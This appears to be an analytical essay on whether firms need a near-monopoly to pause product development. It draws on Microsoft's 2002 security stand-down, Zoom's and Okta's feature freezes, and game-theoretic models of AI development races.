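In November 2002 Microsoft published profits for each of its business lines for the first time (Directions on Microsoft, 2002). The Windows desktop division had made an operating profit of $2.48 billion on revenue of $2.89 billion in a single quarter, a margin of about 85%. Some other divisions were also profitable, although Abrahams (2002) wrote in *Microsoft Shows 85Profit Margins for Windows* that the rest of the company lost money. In the fiscal year that contained the stand-down, from July 2001 to June 2002, the Windows desktop division had a margin of 81%, the division that included Office had 77%, and Server and Tools had 25%. The Windows desktop and Office together earned $14 billion, more than the whole company's operating income, because several other lines lost money.

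Microsoft (2002) reported revenue of $28.4 billion for that year, operating income of $11.9 billion, and $38.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The official $100 million cost of the stand-down, probably a minimum, is less than 1% of each. Microsoft also spent $4.31 billion on research and development that year and employed 20,800 people in that work, which comes to about $207,000 per person. At that rate, 8,500 people would cost $294 million over two months. This is a high estimate because research spending also covers equipment and outside contractors. The table uses both the official figure and a rounded $300 million.

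| Fiscal 2002 | Amount | $100 million as a share | $300 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $28,365 million | 0.35% | 1.1% |
| Operating income, whole company | $11,910 million | 0.84% | 2.5% |
| Operating income, Windows desktop | $7,529 million | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Operating income, Server and Tools | $1,409 million | 7.1% | 21% |
| Cash and short-term investments | $38,652 million | 0.26% | 0.78% |

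The Windows desktop division earned $100 million in about five days. Microsoft absorbed much larger losses elsewhere that year, including $866 million in the division that launched the Xbox console. It also set aside about $660 million for consumer lawsuits, according to the same annual report.

Little of the $100 million was extra spending, because Microsoft would have paid the engineers' salaries anyway. Research and development spending was $1,066 million in the quarter of the stand-down, compared with $1,069 million a year earlier, according to Microsoft's *Form 10-Q for the Quarter Ended March 31, 2002* (2002), though an accounting change hides an underlying rise of perhaps $65 million. Microsoft's main loss was the features those engineers would have written, and how much that matters depends on whether customers go elsewhere for them.

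The server division's figures in the table fit the argument least well. This was the business with real rivals, and its own profits would have covered the halt, even at the higher cost. If the delay had also lost it 5% of a year's revenue, or $282 million, the total would have been at most $582 million, about 41% of the division's annual profit. That would have been painful but survivable. However, the division wasn't a separate company. Microsoft warned that costs in one division could benefit another, and the server shared its source code with desktop Windows. An independent server company would have had to pay for all of that code itself, and might have had much less profit.

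### The same cash without the monopoly

A hypothetical firm with Microsoft's cash and revenue that sold everything in competitive markets would spend the same $100 million to $300 million in staff time on a two-month halt, under 1% of its cash. If the halt also permanently lost it a tenth of its business, it would lose $2.8 billion a year, assuming its costs stayed the same. That would be a much worse result than anything in the server figures, and the firm's cash could cover the loss for more than 13 years.

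Such a firm could survive a pause without a near-monopoly. But its shareholders would lose 28 times the official cost of the stand-down in the first year alone, and its managers would need a very good reason to accept that.

Such a firm would also have found it harder to build up the cash. Microsoft's cash and short-term investments grew from $31.6 billion in June 2001 to $38.7 billion at the end of March 2002, according to its balance sheet for that quarter (Microsoft, 2002). That is almost $800 million a month, and the growth continued through the stand-down.

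### How many flaws would repay the cost

The stand-down may have paid for itself, a possibility all these comparisons leave out. If it did, a firm wouldn't need a sheltered market to justify one. The only figure available for a rough calculation is hearsay. In *What security push?*, a 2007 post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, Eugene Spafford recalled a Microsoft employee saying that responding to a major flaw often cost close to $1 million in staff time, product changes and customer support. Spafford did not know whether this was true.

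If it was, the stand-down had to spare Microsoft 100 such responses to recover $100 million, or 20 a year over five years. To recover $300 million, it had to spare 300. But not every fix would have prevented an emergency, because outsiders might never have found the flaw. If they would have found one in five, the engineers had to fix 500 major flaws to recover $100 million and 1,500 to recover $300 million. Adding the hypothetical $282 million in lost server sales to the $100 million cost raises the number of fixes needed from 500 to about 1,900.

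A review of all of Windows seems capable of reaching a hundred, but much less likely to reach 1,900. The answer therefore depends more on lost sales and on how many of the flaws outsiders would have found than on the engineers' time. Lost sales are the part that market position affects, so a firm with close rivals needs a larger saving to break even. Such a firm might also gain more, because better security could keep customers who would otherwise leave, but the calculation omits this gain.

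Spafford thought the code had definitely improved but doubted that Microsoft had invested wisely, since serious flaws kept turning up in its newer products. Jim Horning, a reader of the post, reasoned from this that if each major flaw really cost $1 million, Microsoft would be trying harder to find the rest, unless its managers believed they had already found nearly all of them.

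## What economic theory predicts

### What a halt has to earn

The break-even calculation for the stand-down set engineers' time and possible lost sales against the emergencies that the repairs might have prevented. Adding the other costs turns it into a rule for any firm. A firm that cares only about profit should halt for T months if

B > cT + D + L + F

B is what the firm gains from the halt, and c is the direct cost per month. D is the profit it loses because its next product is late, L is the value of the customers who leave for good, and F is the extra cost of raising money. D, L and F grow with T, but not always smoothly. Customers may not notice a two-week halt, but many could leave at once if it lasts until a rival's next release.

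B includes only the firm's own gain. The victims of a worm bear most of its cost, and an AI disaster would mostly hurt people who are neither customers nor shareholders of the developer. A firm that follows the inequality will therefore skip some halts that would benefit everyone else.

Comparing two imaginary firms that each halt for two months shows the effect of market position. The numbers are illustrative. Each firm spends $50 million a month on engineers, has customers whose future business is worth $10 billion, and is about to release a new version that should add $30 million a month in profit for two years.

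One firm has captive customers. If a halt delays its new version by two months, its two years of extra profit start and end two months later, which costs it about $12 million at 10% interest. The firm loses 0.1% of its customers because of the halt and pays its bills from its own cash.

The other firm's customers also use rivals' products. A rival will overtake the firm's new version on a date the firm can't control, so the firm loses two months of extra profit outright. It also permanently loses 5% of its customers. It has to borrow $2 billion for five years, and nervous lenders charge it one percentage point more in interest, or $100 million over the five years.

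Halting would save each firm $200 million in emergency repairs. It would also remove a 20% risk of a flaw that would drive away 0.5% of captive customers and 20% of those who also use competing products.

| $ million | Captive customers | Customers who multi-home |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' time | 100 | 100 |
| Delayed profit | 12 | 60 |
| Customers lost for good | 10 | 500 |
| Extra financing | 0 | 100 |
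| Total cost | 122 | 760 |
| Emergency repairs avoided | 200 | 200 |
| Customers kept | 10 | 400 |
| Total benefit | 210 | 600 |

The firm with captive customers gains $88 million by halting, and the firm whose customers multi-home loses $160 million, much as the argument about Microsoft and AI developers would predict. But the loss depends heavily on how many customers the flaw would drive away. If it would drive away 28% of those who multi-home instead of 20%, their supplier would break even by halting. When customers can leave easily, both halting and carrying on with a bad flaw cost more, and theory alone can't determine which effect is larger.

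The example probably also exaggerates what the second firm's customers are worth. *Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the security engineer Ross Anderson, cites a standard result that the value of a customer base should equal the total cost to those customers of switching to a competitor. This is because a firm can charge more than an equally good rival only until leaving becomes cheaper than staying. If the customers who multi-home face a tenth of the switching cost, they are worth $1 billion rather than $10 billion, and the firm's loss from halting falls from $160 million to $70 million.

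This rule understates the value of customers who stay because they prefer the product. Still, losing the customers who can leave most easily often costs the firm the least. A customer who already pays two suppliers can also come back as easily as it left, and if it does, the firm has lost only a few months' revenue.

### Why a near-monopoly may not bother

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year and could earn $130 million with a better product. It would gain only $30 million, because the new profit would mostly replace the old. A newcomer that could take over the market with the same product would gain the full $130 million. Economists call this the replacement effect. Similarly, most buyers of a more secure Windows would have bought the less secure version anyway.

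The replacement effect also means that a company loses little from a delay if its new version mostly replaces sales of the old one. A near-monopoly therefore has both less to gain and less to lose from a halt. This fits the mixed evidence from Microsoft, which neglected security for years and then halted development for two months without much trouble.

Arrow assumed that no newcomer threatened the monopolist. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a threatened monopolist may spend more than its challenger, because it has its whole monopoly profit to protect. Microsoft was secure on the desktop in 2002 but not in web servers or with .NET, and in his memo Gates worried most about .NET.

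Michael Spence reached a related conclusion about quality in 1975. A monopolist that charges everyone the same price bases its product's quality on what the buyer closest to not buying would pay for it. Imagine that a bank would pay $300 more for a secure operating system and a home user would pay $5 more. The improvement costs $50 a copy, so supplying both would cost $100 and be worth $305 to them. But if the monopolist wants to keep both customers, it can raise its price by only $5, so it won't make the improvement.

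But Spence's result also implies that a monopolist has a strong reason to improve security if the customers closest to leaving care most about it. The companies that Gartner told to look for alternatives to IIS were customers of this kind.

Anderson blamed the race to become a monopoly, more than monopoly itself, for poor security. Software markets often have network effects, meaning a product becomes more useful as more people use it, and such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm. It is therefore rational for a firm to release a product early and fix it later, a policy Anderson quoted as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Security also gets in the way of outside programmers, whose support a firm needs to win the market. Windows 95 and 98 had little security. Windows NT had more, but most programs ran with administrator privileges and so could ignore its controls.

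Anderson finished the paper in September 2001, a few months before the stand-down. His account suggests that a firm should neglect security while the market is still open and can return to it after winning. By that reasoning, Microsoft's near-monopoly helped make the stand-down possible, though nobody at Microsoft mentioned this. The worms explain the timing better, because Microsoft had won the desktop years earlier.

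AI developers would be under the same pressure to release early if being first brought a lasting advantage. Writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, doubt that it does. They see few network effects in AI products and think that racing ahead often helps competitors, who copy and reverse-engineer the leader's work. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists several advantages of being first: users' corrections improve a model, a developer's best model helps it build the next one, and an assistant that has learned someone's habits is inconvenient to replace. These advantages don't all depend on network effects, so both views may be partly right, but a lead that others can copy in a few months doesn't justify much risk.

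In *CyberInsecurity*, Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other security specialists explained how monopoly itself could produce flaws. They argued that Microsoft had deliberately tied its programs to Windows so tightly that customers couldn't replace individual parts. This made it harder for customers to switch to another system, and it also made the code more complex and therefore more prone to flaws. They also warned that in a monoculture, where nearly every PC runs the same system, a worm that can infect one PC can infect most of the others.

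The paper has little evidence that a competitive industry would have written safer code, because it doesn't compare Microsoft's record with its rivals'. Its publisher was an industry group whose members included Sun and Oracle, as Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* noted. Its argument about monoculture is stronger because it holds even if Microsoft's code was no worse than anyone else's. But most of the harm from monoculture fell on users, so it increased the public's benefit from a halt much more than Microsoft's.

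Competition doesn't reliably produce secure software either. Anderson borrowed the example of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and once buyers realise that only bad cars are left, the price falls to $1,000. Software buyers can't see a product's flaws, so a firm that spends two months removing them may be unable to charge anything for the work, however many rivals it has.

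### When rivals decide together

Arrow and Spence considered what one firm would do on its own, but AI developers mainly complain about how their rivals would respond. Axios called the developers' situation a prisoner's dilemma, because each seems better off defecting whatever the others do.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that this comparison is wrong if the danger is great enough. In its model, two developers each decide whether to race or pause. If neither builds a superhuman AI, both get zero. If one builds it and keeps control, that developer gains W and the other loses W. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Whichever developer builds the AI has a probability p of losing control of it, in which case both lose D.

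The table shows one developer's average payoff if W is 10 and D is 90.

| | Rival pauses, 5% risk | Rival races, 5% risk | Rival pauses, 20% risk | Rival races, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 0 | −14 | 0 | −26 |
| Developer races | 5 | −4.5 | −10 | −18 |

At a 5% risk of disaster, a developer does better to race whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a developer whose rival has paused does better to pause as well. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. The game changes when the risk, p, reaches W/(W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from a disaster. With these numbers, that threshold is 10%. One reader of the essay objected that W might be as large as D, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

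An agreement is easier in a stag hunt because neither developer wants to break it once it trusts the other to comply. Pausing alone is still a bad idea if the rival keeps racing. At a 20% risk, a developer gets −26 if it pauses alone and −18 if it races too. The developers must also roughly agree about the danger. If one believes the risk is 20% and the other believes it is 5%, the first would keep an agreement and the second would be tempted to break it.

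The size of the disaster doesn't affect a developer's decision when its rival is certain to race. At a 20% risk, each developer expects to lose 18 from the disaster whether or not it joins the race, so only the prize affects its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for a winner-take-all race and concludes that even an enormous shared disaster need not deter anyone. This seems right if a developer's choice can't influence its rivals, but if they would respond to a pause by slowing down, the size of the disaster would affect the developer's decision.

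### How a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known race model, in which teams choose how careful to be rather than just whether to race or pause. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

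A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one wins. Its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, which would make winning worth slightly less than 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any more careful, overtaking it would be worthwhile. The leader therefore accepts a 60% risk of disaster. If e were 1, it would accept an 80% risk.

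This supports the modest version of the argument about Microsoft. A firm with a lead as large as Windows had on the desktop could be as careful as it liked, but when a firm has a close rival, every precaution raises its chance of losing. The model leaves out customers, revenue and investors, however. Its teams also choose only once, so none can slow down and see whether the others follow.

More teams usually mean more danger, because the gap between the best two shrinks. With e and µ both set to 1, the risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Adding teams can make the race safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. The winner is then likely to be a very capable team, which has less need to take risks.

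The risk falls to 50% for two teams and 80% for five if no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Teams that know they are close cut their precautions to stay in front, which they don't do when they can't tell how close they are. A leader that discovers it is far ahead can take more precautions, but with these numbers, knowing that a race is close adds more risk than knowing about a clear lead removes.

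*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how such a race could proceed in an actual industry. One company cuts its safety spending to move up the ranking, the others respond, and the cuts may continue until winning is worth little. This happens only if money spent on safety adds less to speed than money spent elsewhere. If safety work also makes a model easier to sell or build on, companies have less reason to cut it.

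### What the newer models change

The latest models differ on whether the race stops at "barely worth having". In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental work. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for each of them. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a disaster another firm caused, so it may as well try to win.

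The same model gives more reason for optimism when one firm acts first. If that firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should respond by slowing down too. An ordinary promise wouldn't be enough, because the firm could quietly break it.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and respond. Each firm makes one decision, when to stop for good. In the model, the two always push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they go no further than the point at which a firm would stop even if it expected its rival's technology to stay frozen. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and do the same.

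When a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped, the limit on racing can disappear and both firms may race until disaster. Faster news can also backfire if each firm is only moderately sure that the other is rational, because both may then wait for the other to stop first.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, but in their race each team decides only once, so it can use what it knows about a rival only to judge how much risk to take. Firms that keep watching each other can reward restraint with restraint. A developer's public pause is therefore worth more than a secret one, if its rivals can check it.

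In their other model, in which firms can pause and restart, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is easier to sustain when safety research advances faster and when firms care more about distant profits. Under some conditions, the leader pauses on its own until safety research or its rival catches up. A developer that needs to impress investors every few months is likely to care less about distant profits, so dependence on outside money could also make a pause harder in this way.

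*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies how much rivalry discourages AI developers from slowing down. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable, during the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. Gan assumes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by at least 8.3 points. Developers that chose one speed together would accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.25 points. Most of the difference comes from competition for the commercial prize.

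If one developer almost stops this research and the other two are free to respond, those two cut the share of their computing power they spend on it from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%. If all three had to slow down as much as the first, the risk would fall to 6%, so a unilateral pause would achieve about 27% of what a common rule could. If the prize were less valuable, a small cut by one developer could instead make the others speed up.

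These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan adjusted the strength of the contest until the model's developers raced at the assumed speed, so the model can't prove that rivalry makes real developers race. It also leaves customer revenue out of the developers' objective. Still, halving the value of a head start in the model lowers the racing risk from 75% to 49%, which suggests that the value of being first matters a great deal.

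Competition can increase spending on safety when the failures are everyday ones. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. An agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice loses money and reputation. The agencies spend more on preventing this than would maximise their combined profit, because each hopes to take sales from the others. The supplier may spend too little, because its fees capture only part of what safety is worth to the agencies. Tsoy excludes catastrophes, so this result doesn't contradict the race models. A frontier developer is in the supplier's position and may need more pressure to invest in safety than its customers do.

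In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm with a rival has a reason to pause that a monopolist doesn't, because it can learn from the rival's release. Two firms choose when to release similar AI systems, and neither knows whether its own is safe. Releasing first gains market share, but a firm that waits can see what happens to its rival, which tells it a lot about its own system if the two are alike. As the danger rises, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting in the hope that the other will go first. When the danger is very high, both hold back at first and test their systems instead, just as they would if they decided together. In the inequality, what a firm learns from its rivals' accidents increases B.

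### Would fewer developers be safer?

If a company with a near-monopoly loses little by halting work, AI might be safer with fewer developers. The race models partly support this. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from five teams to two doubles the average lead. In Gan's, the risk is 81% with four or five developers, 75% with three and 53% with two. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can sometimes help, and that when there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can make the race safer.

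The size of the lead matters more than the number of firms. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams that are level take no precautions, while a leader among five can be completely safe if it is far enough ahead. A merger between the two front-runners would increase the lead over everyone else, but one between two firms just behind the leader could produce a closer rival and a more dangerous race.

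Having no competitors wouldn't by itself make an AI developer safe. In *Racing to Ruin*, a monopolist takes risks as long as it expects the profits to justify them. Choi and colleagues find that a monopolist releases its AI at the right time only if its share of the possible harm matches its share of the possible benefit. A developer that would bear a tenth of the harm but keep half of the benefit will release too soon.

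Developers with fewer rivals are also under less pressure to fix ordinary faults. The essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* doubts that competition will make AI safe, but accepts that developers hurry to fix untrustworthy models when customers complain, and that one developer's fix puts pressure on the others. A sole supplier's customers could complain but could not switch to a competitor. They would also all depend on the same model, so a single flaw could affect all of them at once, as *CyberInsecurity* warned about Windows.

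The most serious objection to a sole developer is the power it would have. It would decide how fast to proceed and what to charge. A regulator would have to rely on the company for much of its information about the technology, and could hardly shut the company down if hospitals and banks had no other supplier. The developer could also use safety as an excuse to keep competitors out. Geer and his co-authors feared that Microsoft would use security in this way, and Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who have the same worry about government intervention in AI.

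In Gan's model, a common speed limit for three developers reduces the risk to 6%, compared with 53% when there are only two developers. It also leaves customers with a choice of supplier. However, the limit needs constant checking because each developer would gain by secretly breaking it.

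## Software firms that froze features while facing rivals

In 2002 Microsoft could rely on its Windows profits even when it stopped work on products with strong rivals, so its history can't show whether a firm needs a near-monopoly to pause development. Zoom and Okta are a better test because both were independent companies competing with Microsoft. Zoom, which makes video-calling software, froze its features for 90 days from April 2020. Okta, which makes login software, postponed most of its new products by about 90 days in November 2023.

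### Zoom's freeze during the pandemic

Zoom designed its product mainly for businesses. When the Covid-19 pandemic closed offices and schools, its daily users rose from 10 million in December 2019 to 200 million in March 2020, according to Neowin's *Zoom to fix security and privacy issues in 90-day feature freeze*. (Zoom was really counting participants in meetings, so a person who joined three meetings in a day counted three times.)

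The new users brought scrutiny. Critics found that Zoom had secretly installed a server on people's devices, sent data to Facebook and tracked whether people in meetings were paying attention, according to *Zoom CEO Eric Yuan takes a step in the right direction on privacy*. Zoom had also falsely claimed to offer end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company that carries a call from listening in. SpaceX and other large companies banned the software, according to UC Today's *Zoom's Halfway to Realizing 90-Day Security Plan* (2020).

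On 1 April 2020 Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, apologised and announced an immediate feature freeze. He promised to move "all our engineering resources" to trust, safety and privacy, according to Pixel Envy's *Zoom Responds*. The freeze was a month longer than Microsoft's stand-down, and it covered the company's main product while millions of people were choosing a video service for the first time.

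Zoom removed some features, including the attention tracker and an app that drew on LinkedIn profiles, according to Arizona State University's message to staff and students, *April 1, 2020* (2020). It hired three security firms to try to break into its systems and formed a council of 36 security chiefs from other organisations. But it postponed a promised report on government requests for users' data, according to TechRadar's *Zoom confirms it missed this major security milestone*.

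During its 90-day feature freeze in 2020, Zoom released more than 100 features related to privacy, safety or security. They included stronger encryption, a way to report abusive users, and meetings with passwords and waiting rooms by default, according to CRN India's *Zoom CEO Eric Yuan reinforced its commitment to privacy and security standards*. Customers had been asking for changes like these and could see the product improving, so "freeze" is a slightly misleading word for what they experienced. Microsoft's engineers, by contrast, had spent much of the stand-down on flaws that no customer would have noticed.

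Zoom's rivals kept competing during the freeze. Microsoft reported that daily users of Teams, its video and chat service, rose from 44 million in mid-March to 75 million at the end of April. Google announced in late April that it would make its video service, Meet, free for everyone. Zoom customers could easily switch to either, since joining a call takes only a link and many people already used more than one service.

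Zoom grew during the freeze. Its daily participants reached 300 million in April. Its revenue from May to July, which included two of the freeze's three months, was $664 million, 355% more than a year earlier. Its shares closed at $146 on 31 March and fell by about a fifth in the first week of April, but reached about $254 by the end of June.

Most of this growth came from the pandemic. In the quarter before the lockdowns, Zoom's revenue was growing at 78% a year. At that rate, its revenue from May to July would have been about $260 million. The other $400 million is the extra demand from the pandemic minus whatever the freeze cost, and the accounts don't separate the two. Zoom could have lost $100 million of business to Teams and Meet and still reported very fast growth.

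Comparing Zoom with its rivals helps a little in judging the freeze's effect, because the pandemic increased demand for all of them. Zoom's daily participants rose by 50% from March to April, and Teams' daily users rose by 70% from mid-March to the end of April. The companies counted different things over slightly different periods, and Teams started from a smaller base, so this is at most a hint that the freeze slowed Zoom down. The three-month freeze in 2020 is unlikely to have caused Zoom's later decline, when growth fell to 7% in the year to January 2023 and shares dropped below their pre-freeze price, because offices had reopened by then.

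Zoom's example shows that a company doesn't need a near-monopoly to freeze features. Zoom suffered no visible harm, even though it competed with two of the world's richest companies and its customers could easily leave. But demand was growing so fast that Zoom could have replaced many lost customers within days, and few firms can count on that.

### Okta's delayed products

Okta's software lets a company's staff log in to all their applications with one account, so an attacker who breaks into Okta may also be able to reach its customers' systems. In its annual report for the year to January 2024, Okta described its markets as highly competitive and named Microsoft as its principal competitor.

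In September 2023 attackers broke into Okta's customer support system. Okta disclosed the breach on 20 October and at first estimated that it affected 1% of the customers on that system, but by the end of November the company had concluded that it affected all of them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Three other security companies reported that the breach had exposed them too.

Okta had already been breached and had some source code stolen in 2022, and this was its second security plan in 18 months. Axios' *Okta introduces new security plan after October cyberattack* (2024) reports that its chief executive, Todd McKinnon, said Okta had earlier postponed some of the upgrades it was now making. Competition with Microsoft evidently hadn't prevented Okta from neglecting security.

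Accounts differ on how much Okta stopped. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company paused product development for 90 days from early November. McKinnon made a narrower claim to investors, saying that the products announced at Okta's October conference would launch about 90 days late, except for one that went on sale that same week, according to Refinitiv's *Q3 2024 Okta Inc Earnings Call* (2023). In January, during the 90 days, Okta also released a tool for controlling what employees can do inside each application. More than 400 of its 1,000 engineers were working full time on security in late February, so the other 600 or so presumably had different work. Okta's halt is a weaker test than Zoom's because it was only partial.

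Okta's results before, during and after the 90 days come from Refinitiv's transcript and the commentaries Okta published in February and May 2024. Net retention compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same customers paid a year earlier, counting those who left as paying nothing.

| Quarter ending | What was happening | Revenue growth on a year earlier | Net retention | Net new customers |
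|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Breach disclosed 11 days before the end | 21% | 115% | 400 |
| January 2024 | Nearly all of the 90 days | 19% | 111% | 150 |
| April 2024 | Normal development resumes | 19% | 111% | 150 |

Okta lost few existing customers during the 90 days. Gross retention, the share of existing business it kept before counting any extra sales to those customers, stayed in the mid-90% range. Net retention, which includes those sales, fell by four points. Okta blamed the economy, since customers were hiring fewer people and needed fewer logins. This explanation is plausible because Okta said that, even before the breach, it had expected net retention to fall.

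Okta had been adding about 400 customers a quarter, but it added 150 in the quarter when it froze features. Its finance chief, Brett Tighe, had described the economy in November as difficult but stable, so the economy alone is unlikely to account for so large a fall. A new customer can choose Microsoft without having to move off Okta.

But the breach probably deterred more new customers than the delay did. McKinnon described Okta's newer products mainly as things to sell to existing customers, and said the company had plenty to sell in the coming year even with the delay. The slowdown in customer growth also outlasted the halt. Judging by the total in SiliconANGLE (2025), Okta added 700 customers in the year to January 2025, compared with 1,350 the year before.

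McKinnon called the impact of Okta's breach and the response to it minimal, while Tighe said there was likely some effect but that it was "not quantifiable", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Both executives had reason to reassure investors. Okta took in $605 million in revenue in the quarter of the halt, above its forecast of at most $587 million, but it had deliberately made that forecast cautious because of the breach. Its shares rose more than 20% in late trading when it announced these results, according to SiliconANGLE's *Okta shares surge after reporting strong earnings and revenue growth* (2024).

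Long contracts protected Okta. They averaged just over two and a half years, so if renewals were spread evenly, only about a tenth of customers had a chance to leave during the 90 days. The following year is a better test, because about 40% of contracts would have come up for renewal. MarketBeat (2024), summarising Okta's results for the quarter to October 2024, still reported strong gross retention and no measurable effect from the breach. But many unhappy customers may have found leaving too much work, since McKinnon told investors that switching costs were high for companies that had connected Okta to many of their systems.

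Okta also froze features without profits like Microsoft's. It had not reported a quarterly profit since listing its shares in 2017, and it lost $44 million in the quarter of the halt. But it held $2.2 billion in cash and short-term investments, against debt of about half that amount, and its operations brought in more cash than they used, so it could delay its products without asking investors for money.

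### Why Microsoft needed pressure again

As Okta began its 90 days, Microsoft announced its own response to a serious security failure. In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government read e-mail at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. They had stolen a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to confirm that someone has logged in. They could use it to forge logins to almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's e-mail service for organisations.

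The US government asked its Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, to investigate. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) called the attack preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. But the company stopped replacing such keys by hand that year after a large outage, and never finished the automatic system meant to take over. The board quoted Gates's 2002 memo on choosing security over features and concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away" from it.

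Switching costs help explain the drift, since few customers would replace their e-mail, documents and logins over one weak key. Microsoft also charged extra for some of the tools for detecting attacks. The State Department discovered the intrusion in a log available only to customers with a more expensive licence. Selling security separately partly solves the monopolist's problem that Spence described, because the customers who value security most pay for it, but it leaves all other customers without that protection.

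The board found that Microsoft's cloud computing competitors Google, Amazon and Oracle had designed their login systems in ways that would have made this kind of forgery harder. Competition may have contributed, but Google rebuilt its system after hackers attacked it in 2009, which is probably a better explanation in its case. Microsoft competed in the same market without adopting the same controls.

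Like dominant firms, Zoom and Okta waited for a public failure, but they acted faster once it came. Zoom announced its freeze within weeks of the worst criticism, and Okta began its halt about two weeks after disclosing its breach. Microsoft discovered the forged logins in June 2023, and Microsoft (2023) launched its Secure Future Initiative in November, almost three months after the government had announced the board's review. It expanded the programme in May 2024, after the board's report and a second breach, by Russian hackers, according to Microsoft's *Security above all else*. Three companies are too few to prove that competition speeds up the response, and Microsoft's investigation was unusually difficult, but the order is what one would expect if firms respond faster when their customers can leave.

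### Whether Microsoft stopped anything

The board recommended that Microsoft consider giving new features a lower priority across its cloud services and other products until security had improved substantially. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in April 2024 that security would come before all other features and investments, Cybersecurity Dive reported. His memo to staff, published as *Prioritizing security above all else*, was less absolute. Nadella wrote that employees who had to choose between security and another priority should "Do security", and that "in some cases" this would mean putting it ahead of new features. He also tied part of senior executives' pay to progress on security.

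Microsoft changed its priorities but did not call a general halt. In Microsoft's *Barclays Global Tech Conference* (2024), Charlie Bell, who ran the company's security business, recalled Nadella telling its vice presidents to think about security while they were building products. In June 2024 Microsoft did postpone Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves pictures of the user's screen, after security researchers criticised it, but that was one product, and its flaws were already public.

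Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* dismissed Microsoft's claim that its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) was the largest security engineering effort in history, because the company hadn't stopped developing its main software as it had in 2002. But the initiative involved much more labour. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put it at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. That is 374,000 months of work, about 22 times what 8,500 engineers could do in the two months of the stand-down. Microsoft didn't explain how it calculated the figure, but even a tenth of it would be more than twice the effort of 2002.

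A defender of the argument could say that Microsoft stopped in 2002 because Windows had no serious rival, and carried on in 2024, despite spending much more, because it was competing with Amazon and Google in cloud computing and with other companies in AI. The timing fits this explanation, and Thurrott noted that the later programme coincided with Microsoft's rush to put AI into everything.

But the problem in 2023 also needed a different remedy. A review of all of Windows, like the one in 2002, is hard to finish while engineers keep adding code. The failures behind the stolen key were in how Microsoft stored keys, replaced them and monitored its own network, and specialist teams could fix those while other engineers kept writing features. Microsoft had also become rich and large enough to assign tens of thousands of people to security without emptying its product teams. Nobody at Microsoft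 has said publicly whether it considered a wider halt, so we can only guess what part competition played.

| | Zoom | Okta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market position | Popular, but with Teams and Meet as strong rivals | A leading supplier, with Microsoft as its main rival | Dominant in office software, strong rivals in cloud computing |
| Trigger | Privacy scandals and customer bans | Breach of its support system | Theft of government e-mail, then the review board's criticism |
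| Length | 90 days from April 2020 | About 90 days from November 2023 | Began in November 2023 and still running in July 2026, when Microsoft published another progress report |
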